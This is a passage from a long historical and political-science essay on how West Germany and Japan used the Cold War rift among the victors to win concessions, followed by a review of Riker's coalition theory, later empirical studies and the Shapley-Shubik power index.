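Konrad Adenauer became West Germany's first chancellor in September 1949. Under the Occupation Statute, three Allied high commissioners kept control of foreign policy, disarmament and much else. North Korea's invasion of South Korea gave him an opening, because Germany was also divided between a Communist and a Western-backed state, and many West Germans feared they would be next.

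At the end of August 1950, Adenauer sent the high commissioners two memoranda together. In the one on security, *Memorandum über die Sicherung des Bundesgebietes nach innen und außen* (1950), he cited twenty-two Soviet divisions in East Germany, thirteen of them in tank armies, and a fast-growing East German police force. He warned that West Germans were losing confidence that the West could protect them and were sinking into a dangerous lethargy. He renewed an earlier offer to contribute German troops to a West European army, but rejected a separate national army. In the other memorandum, he asked the Western powers to end the state of war, redefine the occupation as protection against outside attack, and base their relations with his government increasingly on treaties.

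Adenauer asked for the security paper to reach the three foreign ministers before they met in New York. Acheson arrived wanting German units in a joint force, and made American reinforcements for Europe depend on them. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, accepted the idea, but Robert Schuman of France refused. The ministers compromised on 19 September. CVCE's *Communiqué on Germany* (1950), a summary from a European documentation centre, reports that they agreed to simplify the Occupation Statute and envisaged German participation in a European army. They also promised to treat an attack on West Germany as an attack on themselves, and allowed it to form mobile police units. Adenauer had received a guarantee and the promise of looser controls before he had raised any troops.

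A month later, the Soviet Union and its allies, including East Germany, met in Prague and charged that the police units amounted to a new German army, according to *Council of Foreign Ministers*, a digest of the meetings. The charge was premature, though Acheson had wanted something close to what it described.

Adenauer soon decided that the promised changes were no longer enough. In his *Aide-mémoire de Konrad Adenauer à la Haute commission alliée* of 16 November 1950, published in French by CVCE, he complained that the Allies meant to drop or relax some controls while keeping the system of Allied rule. He expected to win a majority in parliament for a German contribution, but the Social Democrats were campaigning against it and the public had not taken to the idea. He argued that Germans had to believe their republic was free, or had a good chance of becoming so, before they would think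 it worth any sacrifice.

He was describing a real difficulty. Gustav Heinemann, his interior minister, had resigned in October over the August offer, and "count me out" had become a popular slogan. His voters' reluctance also strengthened his request. The Western powers could station troops in West Germany without asking anyone, but they could hardly force Germans to fight willingly, and if the German parliament had refused, they would not have gotten the divisions they wanted.

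### From the European army to NATO

France tried to get German soldiers without allowing a German army. In October 1950 its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European force under a European defence minister, with national contingents combined in the smallest possible units. The plan became the European Defence Community (EDC). Meanwhile the Allies relaxed the Occupation Statute in March 1951 and let West Germany set up a foreign ministry, which Adenauer ran himself.

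The bargain appears in a draft treaty that American diplomats telegraphed to Washington in August 1951 and the Office of the Historian later published. The first article would have West Germany contribute to an international army in which West German contingents served "on basis of equality". The next would base relations between West Germany and the three powers only on treaties and the general rules of international law.

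On 26 May 1952 in Bonn, the United States, Britain, France and West Germany signed a treaty to end the occupation. The next day France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the European Defence Community (EDC) treaty in Paris. The Bonn treaty could not take effect until the EDC treaty did, so the Allies would not restore West Germany's sovereignty until its soldiers were committed, and Adenauer depended on every other member's parliament. West Germany ratified in 1953. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to drop the EDC without further debate, and Adenauer still had none of what the Bonn treaty promised.

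By then the Americans and the British no longer saw sovereignty purely as something to exchange for West German rearmament. They had been preparing that summer to restore it even if France rejected the army, because they feared that West Germans would turn against Adenauer if he had nothing to show for four years of cooperation. After the vote, Anthony Eden, now the British foreign secretary, proposed bringing West Germany directly into NATO and into an enlarged version of the Brussels Treaty, a West European defence pact of 1948. France accepted after Britain promised to keep troops on the continent. The ministers signed the Paris agreements on 23 October 1954. The occupation ended on 5 May 1955, and four days later West Germany took its seat in NATO.

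West Germany now ran its own domestic and foreign affairs and could raise a national army of about 500,000 men in twelve divisions. Adenauer had turned down such an army in 1950, and the French had devised the EDC to prevent one. In return, he placed the army under NATO command and promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on German soil. He also promised never to use force to reunite the country or change its borders. The three powers kept their troops in West Germany by agreement, and kept their rights over Berlin, reunification and a final peace treaty. Until 1968, they also kept emergency powers to protect their forces.

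The occupation of West Germany ended in May 1955, before the country had supplied any of the troops it had promised in return. The first volunteers received their papers six months later, in November, and the army took about ten years to reach twelve divisions.

### The debt settlement of 1953

West Germany also needed its creditors' goodwill. Germany had stopped paying on its foreign bonds in the 1930s, and West Germany owed the Western powers for food and other aid they had sent since 1945. When the Allies eased the Occupation Statute in March 1951, they made Adenauer accept responsibility for the country's foreign debts.

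Under the London agreement of 27 February 1953, the creditors reduced West Germany's debt from DM 29.7 billion to DM 14.5 billion and gave it much longer to pay. They linked payments to its trade surpluses and provided for arbitration, as Kaiser explains in *One Made It Out of the Debt Trap*. They also postponed some interest until reunification and left reparations to a future peace treaty.

The economic historian Timothy Guinnane attributes much of West Germany's debt relief to the Cold War. He writes on VoxEU, an economics site, that Western strategists had come to care more about tying West Germany to their political and military structures than about unpaid debts. The United States cut its claim for post-war aid from $3.2 billion to $1.2 billion. Guinnane calculates that this reduction was about a quarter of West Germany's foreign debt, so it accounts for roughly half of the relief.

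The Cold War explains the American government's half better than the private bondholders' half. The bondholders had no duty to strengthen the West. They had gone unpaid for almost twenty years, and a smaller debt that West Germany would service was worth more to them than a larger one in default. Guinnane, in *Financial Vergangenheitsbewältigung*, also stresses that the negotiators had learned from the reparations and debt crises of the 1920s and 1930s, which would explain why they linked payments to what the country earned from trade. But the victors of 1918 knew about those crises as they happened and still took years to reduce their demands. In 1953 the Americans had a rival in Europe that could gain from a German collapse, which made the lesson easier to apply.

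### Stalin's offer

The Soviet Union made its own bid on 10 March 1952, eleven weeks before the Bonn and Paris signings. Stalin's government sent a proposed treaty to the three Western powers rather than to Adenauer. The Office of the Historian's *The Soviet Ministry for Foreign Affairs to the Embassy* contains the full text. The treaty would have reunited Germany within the borders set at the Potsdam conference of 1945, without the land beyond the Oder and Neisse. All foreign troops would leave within a year of the treaty taking effect. Germany could trade freely, keep its own army, navy and air force, and make weapons up to a limit set in the treaty. In exchange, it would join no alliance directed against any country that had fought it.

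The draft also promised full civil rights to former officers and former Nazis, except those serving sentences for crimes. The offer was aimed at the same men the Americans were hoping to recruit.

In their reply of 25 March, the Western powers insisted on free elections throughout Germany before a united government negotiated anything. They also objected to the proposed army. In its note, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images as *Note from the American Embassy in Moscow to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1952), the United States described German national forces as inconsistent with a defensive European community that would prevent a revival of militarism. Less than three years later the same governments agreed to a West German national army in NATO, which gave Adenauer one of the main things Stalin had offered, but without reunification.

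Historians have long disagreed about whether the West missed a chance to reunify Germany. The Western governments regarded the note as a ruse to stop the European army, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *A missed chance for reunification*. Some historians who have studied the Soviet foreign ministry's drafts think Stalin meant the offer and hoped until late March to keep West German soldiers out of the Western bloc. Both views could be right, since a neutral Germany would also have stopped the European army. The Soviet government never had to show whether it would have accepted an election that the East German Communists were likely to lose.

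Adenauer did not want the question tested. According to the editorial commentary on McCloy's *Drei Telegramme des US-Hochkommissars John McCloy an Außenminister Dean Acheson* (1952), a set of telegrams from the American high commissioner, he knew how strongly Germans hoped for reunification and that his own policy made it less likely. But he saw no alternative to the American alliance. He could have used Stalin's note to seek better terms from the Western powers, but only by appearing willing to accept it, and he feared that this would lose him their trust.

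### Why the split divided Germany

When the victors fell out over Germany, each already had troops in part of it, so each could keep that part without having to compete for the whole country. Dividing the defeated party is a form of pre-emption because it stops each side from taking the other's part, though neither side seems to have planned it that way in 1945. Withdrawing would have been riskier for either side than staying.

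The division also determined who benefited. Adenauer bargained for West Germans, while about eighteen million East Germans bore the burden of the war much longer. The Soviet Union took reparations from them until 1953, and Soviet tanks put down their uprising that June. The German History in Documents and Images entry *Sowjetischer Grundriß eines Friedensvertrages* (1952) describes how rearming gave West Germany a chance to end limits on its sovereignty, while each step into the Western alliance made a lasting division more likely.

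The same four powers occupied Austria in zones, but it recovered its independence as one country in May 1955, the month West Germany joined NATO, and promised to stay neutral. Austria had seven million people and no industrial region like the Ruhr, so both sides could leave it alone without losing much, and its zones had always shared a single government. Probably neither side would have let Germany go on those terms.

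Japan escaped partition because only the United States had landed large forces there. In August 1945 Stalin asked Truman for an occupation zone in the northern half of Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost large island, and Truman refused. The Soviet army took the Kurile Islands, north-east of Hokkaido, and the Americans took Okinawa and the rest of the Ryukyu Islands in the south. The Americans and the Soviets did divide Korea, which Japan had ruled since 1910, although the Koreans had not started the war.

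### Yoshida offers the bases

Japan's prime minister, Shigeru Yoshida, wanted the occupation to end. Before the Korean War, the American armed forces were in no hurry to end it, because they might lose their bases under a peace treaty. MacArthur, however, thought bases in Japan were unnecessary. In April 1950 he told a colleague that 95 per cent of Japanese opposed them, and that the Americans should drop the idea of having bases there unless Japan wholeheartedly asked for them.

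On 2 May 1950 Yoshida's finance minister, Hayato Ikeda, secretly told an American official in Washington that Yoshida wanted a treaty as soon as possible and expected that American troops would have to stay to protect it. If the United States hesitated to ask for this, Ikeda said, Japan would find a way to offer it. Sugita (2016) writes in *The Yoshida Doctrine as a Myth* that Washington had hoped for exactly this.

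Less than three weeks later, Yoshida publicly took the opposite line. He told reporters that the United States would keep no bases after the peace treaty, according to The Press (1950), a New Zealand newspaper. He told parliament the same in July, while privately assuring the British representative in Tokyo that he intended to let the Americans stay. Sugita thinks he was trying to strengthen his bargaining position and contain anti-American feeling at home. The denials also suggested that the concession would hurt him politically, which helped him ask for something in return.

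Yoshida was offering bases that the Americans already occupied, so his consent was worth something only if they were about to leave. It mattered because officials in Washington disagreed about prolonging the occupation. According to a May 1950 news report in Papers Past, the State Department feared that a longer occupation would alienate the Japanese and make them more receptive to Moscow, while the Defence Department thought only American command could keep them away from Soviet influence. If Japan invited the Americans to stay, both departments could be satisfied.

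### How large an army?

The peace talks began in Tokyo in January 1951, seven months after the Korean War started. According to the documents, Dulles told Yoshida on 29 January that nobody expected a large contribution to collective defence at first, but that Japan should make "at least a token contribution". Yoshida gave a vague answer. One of his aides, Jiro Shirasu, had suggested that Japan supply the West from its factories. Some histories describe a larger demand, for a Japanese army of 300,000 or more, which Yoshida successfully resisted.

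The Americans then asked how big the first stage might be, and offered money and equipment. The Japanese asked how much. On 3 February they proposed land and sea security forces totalling 50,000, in addition to the 75,000 men of the National Police Reserve, which MacArthur's headquarters had ordered the previous July. This satisfied Dulles, who needed some commitment to persuade the American armed forces, who cared more about the bases than about Japanese soldiers, to accept a treaty.

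The larger figure came from the American Joint Chiefs of Staff that December. They planned to expand the police reserve into an army of 300,000 men in ten divisions, assuming Japan would amend its constitution to permit this (*Memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Secretary of Defense*, Office of the Historian, 1951).

In December 1952 the ambassador, Robert Murphy, and General Mark Clark, the American commander in the Far East, met Yoshida to complain that Japan's force had still not reached its limit of 110,000, let alone 300,000. *The Ambassador in Japan (Murphy) to the Department of State* reports that the foreign minister called recruiting disappointing, though it had recently raised the total from 77,000 to about 99,000, and promised that the force would reach its limit shortly. Clark had only two and a third divisions in Japan and wanted the Japanese to take over the ground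 defence of Hokkaido. He also said that it was hard to justify holding equipment for them while South Korea was asking for it.

Yoshida answered that the Americans had taught the Japanese to distrust armies, and that people needed time to change their minds. Shirasu had made the same case to Dulles earlier that month, according to *Memorandum of Conversation, by John Foster Dulles* (1952), adding that haste could bring the Socialists to power on a platform of "neutrality". Dulles, who was about to become secretary of state, replied that he had never publicly urged Japan to rearm. He thought the decision to rearm should come from the Japanese, but that they would have to bear a fair share of the common defence.

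In October 1953, American officials asked Ikeda for 325,000 ground troops, and he offered 180,000. Japan set up the Self-Defence Forces the next year with a ground force of 130,000. In early 1955, the American embassy concluded that Japan could have done more but was unwilling to for political reasons. It still advised patience, arguing in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Japan to the Department of State* that the American stake in Japan was too great to risk for momentary gains.

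### The treaties of 1951 and their price

Japan signed a peace treaty with forty-eight countries in San Francisco on the morning of 8 September 1951, and a security treaty with the United States that afternoon. The peace treaty demanded much less of Japan than the Treaty of Versailles had demanded of Germany in 1919. It did not limit Japan's army or industry, and it left reparations to later agreements with individual countries. In a speech, Dulles called it both generous to a defeated enemy and "an act of enlightened self-interest" ("The World and Japan" Database, 1951).

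The security treaty was harsher. American forces could stay in and around Japan but had no duty to defend it. At the Japanese government's request, they could put down large riots that a foreign power had stirred up. Under Article II, Japan could not give any other country bases or troop transit rights without American consent. The treaty would lapse only when both governments agreed that other arrangements had replaced it.

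Yoshida also had to accept the American choice of which Chinese government to deal with, although he had hoped to trade with the mainland. Before the US Senate voted on the peace treaty, Dulles got him to sign a letter, dated 24 December 1951, promising that Japan would make peace with the defeated Nationalists on Taiwan and not with the Communist government in Beijing.

The people of Okinawa fared worst. Under Article 3 of the peace treaty, the United States took over the administration of the Ryukyus, while Japan kept what Dulles called residual sovereignty, meaning a title to the islands without the right to govern them. Dulles had warned Yoshida in January 1951 not to let a campaign for their return begin. Yoshida seemed to accept this, according to the minutes of a staff meeting in *Memorandum by Mr. Robert A. Fearey*. The Americans returned the northern group, the Amami islands, in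 1953, but meant to keep Okinawa for as long as there was tension in the Far East. In a telegram before the announcement of the return, in the files of the Office of the Historian, Dulles said he would stress the need for Japan to do more for its security.

### The Soviet approach to Japan

The Soviet Union had not signed the San Francisco treaty, was blocking Japan's entry into the United Nations, and still held Japanese prisoners from 1945. In January 1955 the Japanese ambassador told Dulles that Soviet representatives had called that month at the home of Ichiro Hatoyama, who had just replaced Yoshida as prime minister (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 28, 1955*). The United States did not forbid talks, but it told its embassy in Tokyo that it expected any agreement to leave its security treaty with Japan and Japan's treaty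 with Taiwan untouched (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Japan*).

In the negotiations, the Soviet Union offered to return Shikotan and the Habomai islands, which lie just off Hokkaido, but not the much larger Kunashiri and Etorofu. Japan's foreign minister, Mamoru Shigemitsu, was considering this offer when he met Dulles in London on 19 August 1956. *Dulles' Comments on the Japan-Soviet Negotiations* (1956), in "The World and Japan" Database, records their conversation. Dulles pointed to Article 26 of the peace treaty, under which Japan had to give the signatories any better terms it gave another state. If Japan recognised Soviet sovereignty over the Kuriles, he said, the United States could claim full sovereignty over the Ryukyus.

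Dulles then softened the threat, saying that the United States would not necessarily make that claim but that he could not speak for future governments. He also gave Shigemitsu an argument to use against the Soviets, suggesting that he repeat the American position to Moscow and warn that the Americans might stay in Okinawa forever and "no Japanese Government could survive". On 28 August Dulles confirmed to the press that he had raised Article 26, according to a transcript also held by "The World and Japan" Database.

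The next month the Americans declared in a formal note that Kunashiri and Etorofu had always been part of Japan and that Japan had no right to transfer the islands it had renounced (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). This supported Japan's largest claim without requiring any American concession, and made a compromise over the two smaller islands harder to defend in Japan. Panov's *The Soviet-Japanese Joint Declaration of 1956*, a Russian account, argues that the Americans kept changing their position on the islands partly to protect themselves from demands to return Okinawa. The London conversation gives this argument some support, since Dulles himself brought up Okinawa. But Japanese conservatives were also divided over the islands, so the talks might have stalled even without Dulles.

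Japan and the Soviet Union signed a joint declaration on 19 October 1956 that ended the state of war and restored diplomatic relations without a peace treaty. The Soviet Union agreed to free the remaining Japanese prisoners and support Japan's admission to the UN, which followed in December. It also promised to hand over Shikotan and the Habomais after the two countries signed a peace treaty, which they never did. In January 1960, when Japan signed a new security treaty with the United States, the Soviet Union said it would hand over the islands only if all foreign troops also left Japan.

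### The revision of 1960

Japan's small army had delayed that new treaty. In August 1955 Shigemitsu asked Dulles for a mutual defence pact, and Dulles told him that Japan was not yet strong enough to join one. By 1957 the American embassy was worried that Japanese resentment of the 1951 terms would lead to neutrality, and Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi was asking for changes without promising a bigger army.

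The treaty that Kishi signed in January 1960 committed the United States to defend Japan but did not commit Japan to defend the United States, as the Heritage Foundation's *Japanese Defense Policy* explains. After ten years, either side could end it with a year's notice. It dropped the riot clause and the veto over bases for other countries, and the Americans promised to consult Japan before making major changes to their forces there. They kept their bases, and Okinawa stayed outside the treaty. Hundreds of thousands of Japanese demonstrated against it because it tied Japan to one side of the Cold War. Kishi got it through parliament, cancelled a visit by President Eisenhower, and resigned.

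### Leverage without a choice of sides

| | West Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| End of occupation | May 1955 | April 1952 |
| Armed forces | National army of about 500,000 planned, under NATO command, with no home-made atomic, biological or chemical weapons | Ground force of 130,000 in 1954, under a constitution that still renounced armed forces |
| Promise of defence | From the Western powers in 1950, from NATO in 1955 | From the United States in 1960 |
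| Foreign troops | Stayed by treaty | Stayed by treaty, with no end date until 1960 |
| Territory | Recovered the Saar from French control in 1957, but not East Germany or the land beyond the Oder and Neisse | Recovered the Amami islands in 1953 and Okinawa in 1972, but not the Kuriles |

Neither government could have joined the Soviet side. American troops were in both countries, and Article II of the 1951 security treaty would have let the United States veto a Soviet base in Japan. Adenauer and Yoshida were also convinced anti-Communists whom the Americans trusted. A defeated country in that position would normally win few concessions.

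Sugita argues that a weak, beaten Japan could not have carried out a policy against the will of the United States, and that Yoshida kept his army small because Washington accepted it. He has good evidence for the years up to 1951, because most American officials were not yet demanding the rearmament that Yoshida resisted. MacArthur had opposed it, the State Department was doubtful, and the Central Intelligence Agency warned that a rearmed Japan might come to terms with the Communists if its economy required it.

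His argument is weaker for the years after that. From December 1951 the American services wanted 300,000 men, and in 1953 American negotiators asked for even more. By 1958 Japan had authorised a ground force of only about 170,000, yet it had kept American protection and most of its aid. The Americans could have threatened to withdraw, but that would have endangered the bases they valued most. Yoshida and his successors could control how fast Japan rearmed because the Americans could not create a Japanese army by force, and because the alternative to a slow conservative government might have been a neutral Socialist one.

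Adenauer used the same fear. He reminded the Allies that other Germans might prefer neutrality if he won no concessions, though he did not threaten to accept Stalin's terms himself. A leader who would never change sides can therefore still gain from a rival's offer if it might tempt his voters. This works only with a patron that wants willing partners and has to care who wins the loser's elections. The Soviet Union wanted East German soldiers too, and created an East German army in 1956 without offering voters a choice.

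Adenauer and Yoshida offered different things, and their treaties reflect this. The Western powers needed West German divisions and could not get them without the Germans' consent, so Adenauer obtained a formally equal place in an alliance, with a promise of defence. Yoshida offered permission for bases that the Americans already held, and withheld the army for which they would have given more. He got an earlier peace and a cheaper defence, but Japan did not receive a promise like West Germany's until 1960. When Ikeda compared the American treatment of the two countries in 1954, an American diplomat told him that the Germans had gone to work while the Japanese had "wasted their substance", according to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian.

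The quarrel with the Soviet Union may not explain all of this. Many American officials wanted both countries prosperous and friendly to avoid repeating the mistakes of 1919, and might eventually have restored them without a Cold War. But the quarrel does explain the timing. In late 1949 Acheson had ruled out rearming even Japan. Within three months of the invasion of South Korea, he was pressing for German divisions and had agreed with the secretary of defence that the Japanese peace treaty should not restrict rearmament.

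Adenauer feared most that the victors' quarrel would end too soon. He said in 1953 that his nightmare was called Potsdam, after the conference where the victors had settled Germany's future without any Germans. In the Bonn treaty, he got the three Western powers to promise to work for a reunited, democratic Germany. Because the Cold War lasted for decades, they did not have to act on the promise until 1990, when the Soviet Union was ready to let East Germany go. The British and French leaders disliked the prospect of a larger Germany, but they went along with reunification after the United States backed it. The four victors then gave up their remaining rights in a treaty that both German states also signed.

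## How often victors fall out: the evidence since 1962

The Cold War began so soon after the victory of 1945 that many scholars came to see quarrels among victors as normal. In 1962 the American political scientist William Riker offered an explanation in *The Theory of Political Coalitions*, using game theory to argue that complete victory breaks up the winning side. Researchers who later tested this against the historical record got very different answers, largely because they disagreed about what counts as falling out.

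### Riker's argument

Riker assumed that politics is often *zero-sum*, so the winners can gain only what the losers lose. Suppose five players compete and each has one unit to lose. If three combine against two, they take two units and get two-thirds of a unit each. If four combine against one, they take one unit and get a quarter each. If all five combine, they gain nothing because there is nobody left to take from. Riker concluded that people form coalitions just large enough to win, as far as they can judge, and no larger, which he called the size principle. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, traces the principle to the theory of games that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

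A wartime alliance may start out at about the size it needs to win. If it wins completely, the enemy is out of the contest and the alliance includes everyone who is left. On Riker's reasoning, the allies can then gain only at one another's expense. He concluded, in a passage that Davis quotes, that "the winning coalitions of total war do not long survive victory." His evidence was the diplomacy after the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. In 1815 Britain and Austria allied with France against their wartime partners. After 1918 the United States rejected the peace treaty, and Britain and France argued about how hard to press Germany. After 1945 the Western powers and the Soviet Union became enemies.

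The argument is weakest on what happens after the fighting stops. A war to the finish may be close to zero-sum, but a peace usually isn't, because all the victors can gain from trade, smaller armies and guarding jointly against the old enemy. Riker dealt with this by assuming that the winners would keep their wartime habits of thought for some time. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, writing in the same year, thought pure conflict was fairly rare in politics. Martin Shubik, a game theorist who reviewed Riker's manuscript for Yale University Press, recommended publishing it but thought it relied too heavily on the zero-sum assumption. He thought it mattered more that political dealings may go on indefinitely.

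The size principle is also hard to test. Riker allowed that leaders who are unsure who will join them recruit more partners than they need. In his example, two blocs of 48 compete for five uncommitted players, and each needs three of them for a majority of 101. Since some may refuse, a bloc does better to make offers to four or five. The extra offers help a small party that two rivals are courting. But as Damiani points out, Riker's allowance also lets a defender of the theory blame uncertainty whenever a coalition turns out larger than predicted.

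Riker's examples from American history have a different weakness. He looked for oversized coalitions that had shrunk, such as the Democratic-Republican party, which had almost no opposition after the War of 1812 and had broken into factions by the 1820s. Examples chosen this way can show that the pattern occurs, but not how often.

Riker's reasoning also offers little to a defeated party. It applies best when victory removes the loser, who then cannot ally with any of the victors. France could benefit from the victors' disagreements in 1815 only because they had left it with a government and an army, so they were never quite the coalition of everyone that Riker described.

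### Davis's five coalitions

Davis complained that scholars had accepted that victors fall out, though little research supported the idea. He examined five great-power coalitions, from the one that beat Napoleon to the one that beat Hitler, to see whether the allies fell out after their victory. Where they did, he traced the decisions that led to the dispute to see whether the spoils or fear of one another had caused it, as the usual theory expects.

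He found that the coalitions against Napoleon and in the Crimean War both held together. In 1856 Britain and France pressed Austria to leave the Danubian principalities, in what is now Romania. The British prime minister, Palmerston, worried about the growth of French power, but he responded by making a new treaty with France because he thought he could control it better as an ally.

In the Danish case, Davis agrees that Prussia and Austria could not go on cooperating after 1864, but he denies that the spoils were the reason, since they had divided the duchies between them in August 1865. In his view, the duchies were a proxy for a much larger dispute over how to unite Germany and who would lead it.

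After the First World War, Britain and France disagreed about reparations, which the victors had set at 132 billion gold marks. Britain wanted to give Germany more time to pay, but in January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr to force it to pay. Davis argues that Britain would have resisted if it had feared French domination, but it stood by. Britain and France settled the dispute with American help in 1924, and the next year they signed the Locarno treaties with Germany, which guaranteed its border with France. Germany got easier terms because the victors disagreed, even though they never split.

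Only the Second World War coalition fits the theory, and Davis thinks it fits only in part. The victors did turn against one another, but the theory expects weaker states to join the weaker side, and Britain joined the stronger side, the United States. The Americans were also willing to accept large Soviet territorial gains, and the victors did divide Germany. Davis thinks the decisive cause was Stalin's refusal to allow free elections in Eastern Europe, and he doubts that a democratic Soviet Union would have ended up in a Cold War with the West. More generally, he concludes that allies fall out when they cannot agree on the principles of the postwar order.

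His verdicts look different beside the dates on which major members of each coalition next fought one another.

| Coalition against | Davis's verdict | Next war between major members | Delay after victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon, 1815 | Held together | Britain against Russia, 1854 | 38 years |
| Russia, 1856 | Held together | France against Austria, 1859 | 3 years |
| Denmark, 1864 | Broke up, but over Germany | Prussia against Austria, 1866 | Under 2 years |
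| Germany, 1918 | Held together | Italy against Britain and France, 1940 | Nearly 22 years |
| Germany and Japan, 1945 | Broke up, partly as predicted | China against the United States, in Korea, 1950 | 5 years |

Some of these wars are doubtful evidence that the victors fell out. Austria joined the alliance against Russia but sent no troops to the Crimea, and China changed governments between 1945 and 1950. Nobody would blame the Crimean War on the victory over Napoleon. Someone who counted every later war would say that all five coalitions broke up, but Davis finds one clear case in the same history.

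Davis gets this result by using strict criteria. He counts a falling-out if the allies seek support against one another, or if they fail to agree on the spoils because each fears the others will gain more. The second criterion includes the motive, so a war between former allies over something else does not count. That makes sense for testing a theory about motives, but a defeated party would have the same opening whatever its conquerors were fighting about. Davis also seems to apply the first criterion loosely, since Britain and Austria sought French support against their allies in January 1815, and Prussia allied with Italy against Austria in the spring of 1866.

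Some experimental evidence also counts against Davis's view that quarrels over spoils rarely matter. In an experiment by Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015), allies who had beaten a common enemy could share the prize peacefully or fight over it. They fought more often when peaceful sharing would have given them unequal amounts. Letting them promise beforehand not to attack each other did not help, because the promises weren't binding. The expectation of a later fight also made the alliance less likely to beat the enemy. Unlike the players in this experiment, the parties at a peace conference can offer one another many things besides a share of the prize. But the result suggests that unequal gains can start a fight even where the partners have no quarrel over principles.

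### Twelve coalitions out of twenty-six

Julianne Phillips and Scott Wolford avoided most of the argument about motives by counting wars. In *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (2021), they report that twenty-six coalitions have won wars since 1815, and that in twelve of these coalitions at least two members later fought each other. That rate, 46 per cent, is much higher than Davis's one case in five.

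The figure needs some care, because large coalitions have more chances to enter the count. Two allies make only one pair that might fight, while six make fifteen. Old coalitions have also had more time to break down than recent ones. War is also a poor measure of whether a loser had an opening. Austria and Britain never fought Prussia or Russia in 1815, and the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war over Germany, yet France and West Germany gained a great deal from those quarrels. Denmark's conquerors did fight each other, but Denmark got only a promise that they later cancelled.

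Phillips and Wolford mainly wanted to explain why some coalitions last. They built a game-theoretic model in which the victors' relative power changes after the war and the defeated side may try to overturn the settlement. In the model, shifting power can lead the victors to war because they can no longer believe one another's promises. But a strong defeated side that wants revenge can make those promises believable again, and so preserve the peace.

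A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two equally strong victors split spoils worth 100 a year equally for five years. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 20. Both know that after the first year one will have grown so much stronger that the other would have only a one-in-five chance of winning.

If the declining victor fights now, it has an even chance of winning 500, which is worth 250, or 230 after subtracting the 20 lost in fighting. If it waits a year, its chance of winning the remaining 400 will be worth only 80, or 60 after the same loss. The growing victor will then have no reason to leave it more than 60 over the next four years. Even if the growing victor gave up everything in the first year, the declining victor would end up with only 160, so it does better to fight now. Both would do better if they kept sharing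 equally, since each would get 250, but the growing victor cannot credibly promise to keep sharing once it is stronger.

Now suppose that the defeated side is waiting to take the spoils back, and that the two victors have to guard them together. If the growing victor cuts its partner's share to 15 a year, the partner has little reason to keep guarding. A strong loser might then take back 60, leaving the growing victor with 25 a year instead of its original 50. The growing victor does better to keep to the original division, and since both victors know this, the declining one has no reason to start a war. If the loser could take back only 10, the growing victor would still have 75 a year after cheating its partner, so its promise to keep to the original division would again not be credible.

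Phillips and Wolford then tested whether the same pattern held for the outbreak of war between former partners. Shifts of power within a coalition were associated with a higher probability of war between its members, but only when the defeated side was not too powerful. This supports the model, though it is a correlation, and all the pairs of states and years in the tests come from only twenty-six coalitions. Winning coalitions whose enemy stays strong may also differ in other ways. For instance, their members may have fought together longer and built closer ties.

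The count of twelve also seems to fit the Cold War better than one might expect, given that the two main rivals avoided fighting each other. In his earlier book, *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, Wolford traced the wars in Korea and Vietnam to rivalries that arose when the coalition of 1945 broke up. The superpowers kept the peace over Germany, where their own armies faced each other, and fought or paid for wars where they had less at stake.

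### Neither too strong nor too weak

A defeated party has leverage when its strength lies somewhere between two limits. The finding about strong losers sets the upper limit. If the victors fear the loser more than they fear each other, they stay together and neither will help it recover. The test *c* > *a* − *b* sets the lower limit, since a loser that fails it is not worth recruiting. With victors at 48 and 42, a loser at 40 would pass easily, but each victor might well think the loser as dangerous as its rival.

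France was within these limits in January 1815, when its army made it a useful ally and it asked for no land. It exceeded them in March, when Napoleon took over the same army and the four victors reunited. West Germany had no army for its neighbours to fear in 1950, so the Americans could propose giving it one. But French resistance over the next four years suggests that West Germany was still close to the upper limit.

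Riker's size principle suggests that a faction will prefer a partner with little more strength than it needs to win, since a stronger one will expect a larger share. Fotini Christia found something similar in civil wars, according to a roundtable on her book published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars. She argues that armed groups want enough allies to win, but as few as possible, so that each keeps more power afterwards. A loser's weakness may therefore make it an attractive recruit, but it also means the loser will get little in return.

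The declining victor in the example wants to fight early, while the two sides are still evenly matched. A fairly weak loser could decide the war at that point, so this is also when the declining victor has the strongest reason to approach the loser. But hatred of the old enemy is also strongest in the first years after a war, so the period in which the loser is both useful and acceptable may be short.

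Victors sometimes understand how much a common enemy holds them together. Davis recounts that in 1815 Tsar Alexander opposed breaking up France partly because he thought Austria and Prussia would follow their own policies in central Europe if they no longer had to worry about the French. France's strength helped it even though the victors had not split, because Alexander wanted it to stay strong enough to frighten the others.

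## When a weak party counts: game theory since the 1950s

A loser that is neither too strong nor too weak may have something to offer one of its conquerors, but it still needs to know how much it can get in return and whether the conqueror will keep its side of the bargain. Game theorists came to this problem by studying votes in committees. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the game theorist Martin Shubik, proposed a way to measure how much each member of a legislature matters and applied it to the United States Congress.

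They imagined the members joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the pivotal member is the one whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A member's *power index* is the share of orders in which it is pivotal. Suppose that a coalition needs more than 50 to win in the first section's example, where the victors have 48 and 42 and the loser has 10.

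| Order of joining | Running total | Who tips the balance |
|---|---|---|
| 48, 42, 10 | 48, then 90 | The 42 |
| 48, 10, 42 | 48, then 58 | The 10 |
| 42, 48, 10 | 42, then 90 | The 48 |
| 42, 10, 48 | 42, then 52 | The 10 |
| 10, 48, 42 | 10, then 58 | The 48 |
| 10, 42, 48 | 10, then 52 | The 42 |

Each of them tips the balance twice, so each has an index of one third. The sizes could differ even more without changing this. Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power*, a page on a mathematics website, works through blocs of 49, 49 and 2 and also gives each a third.

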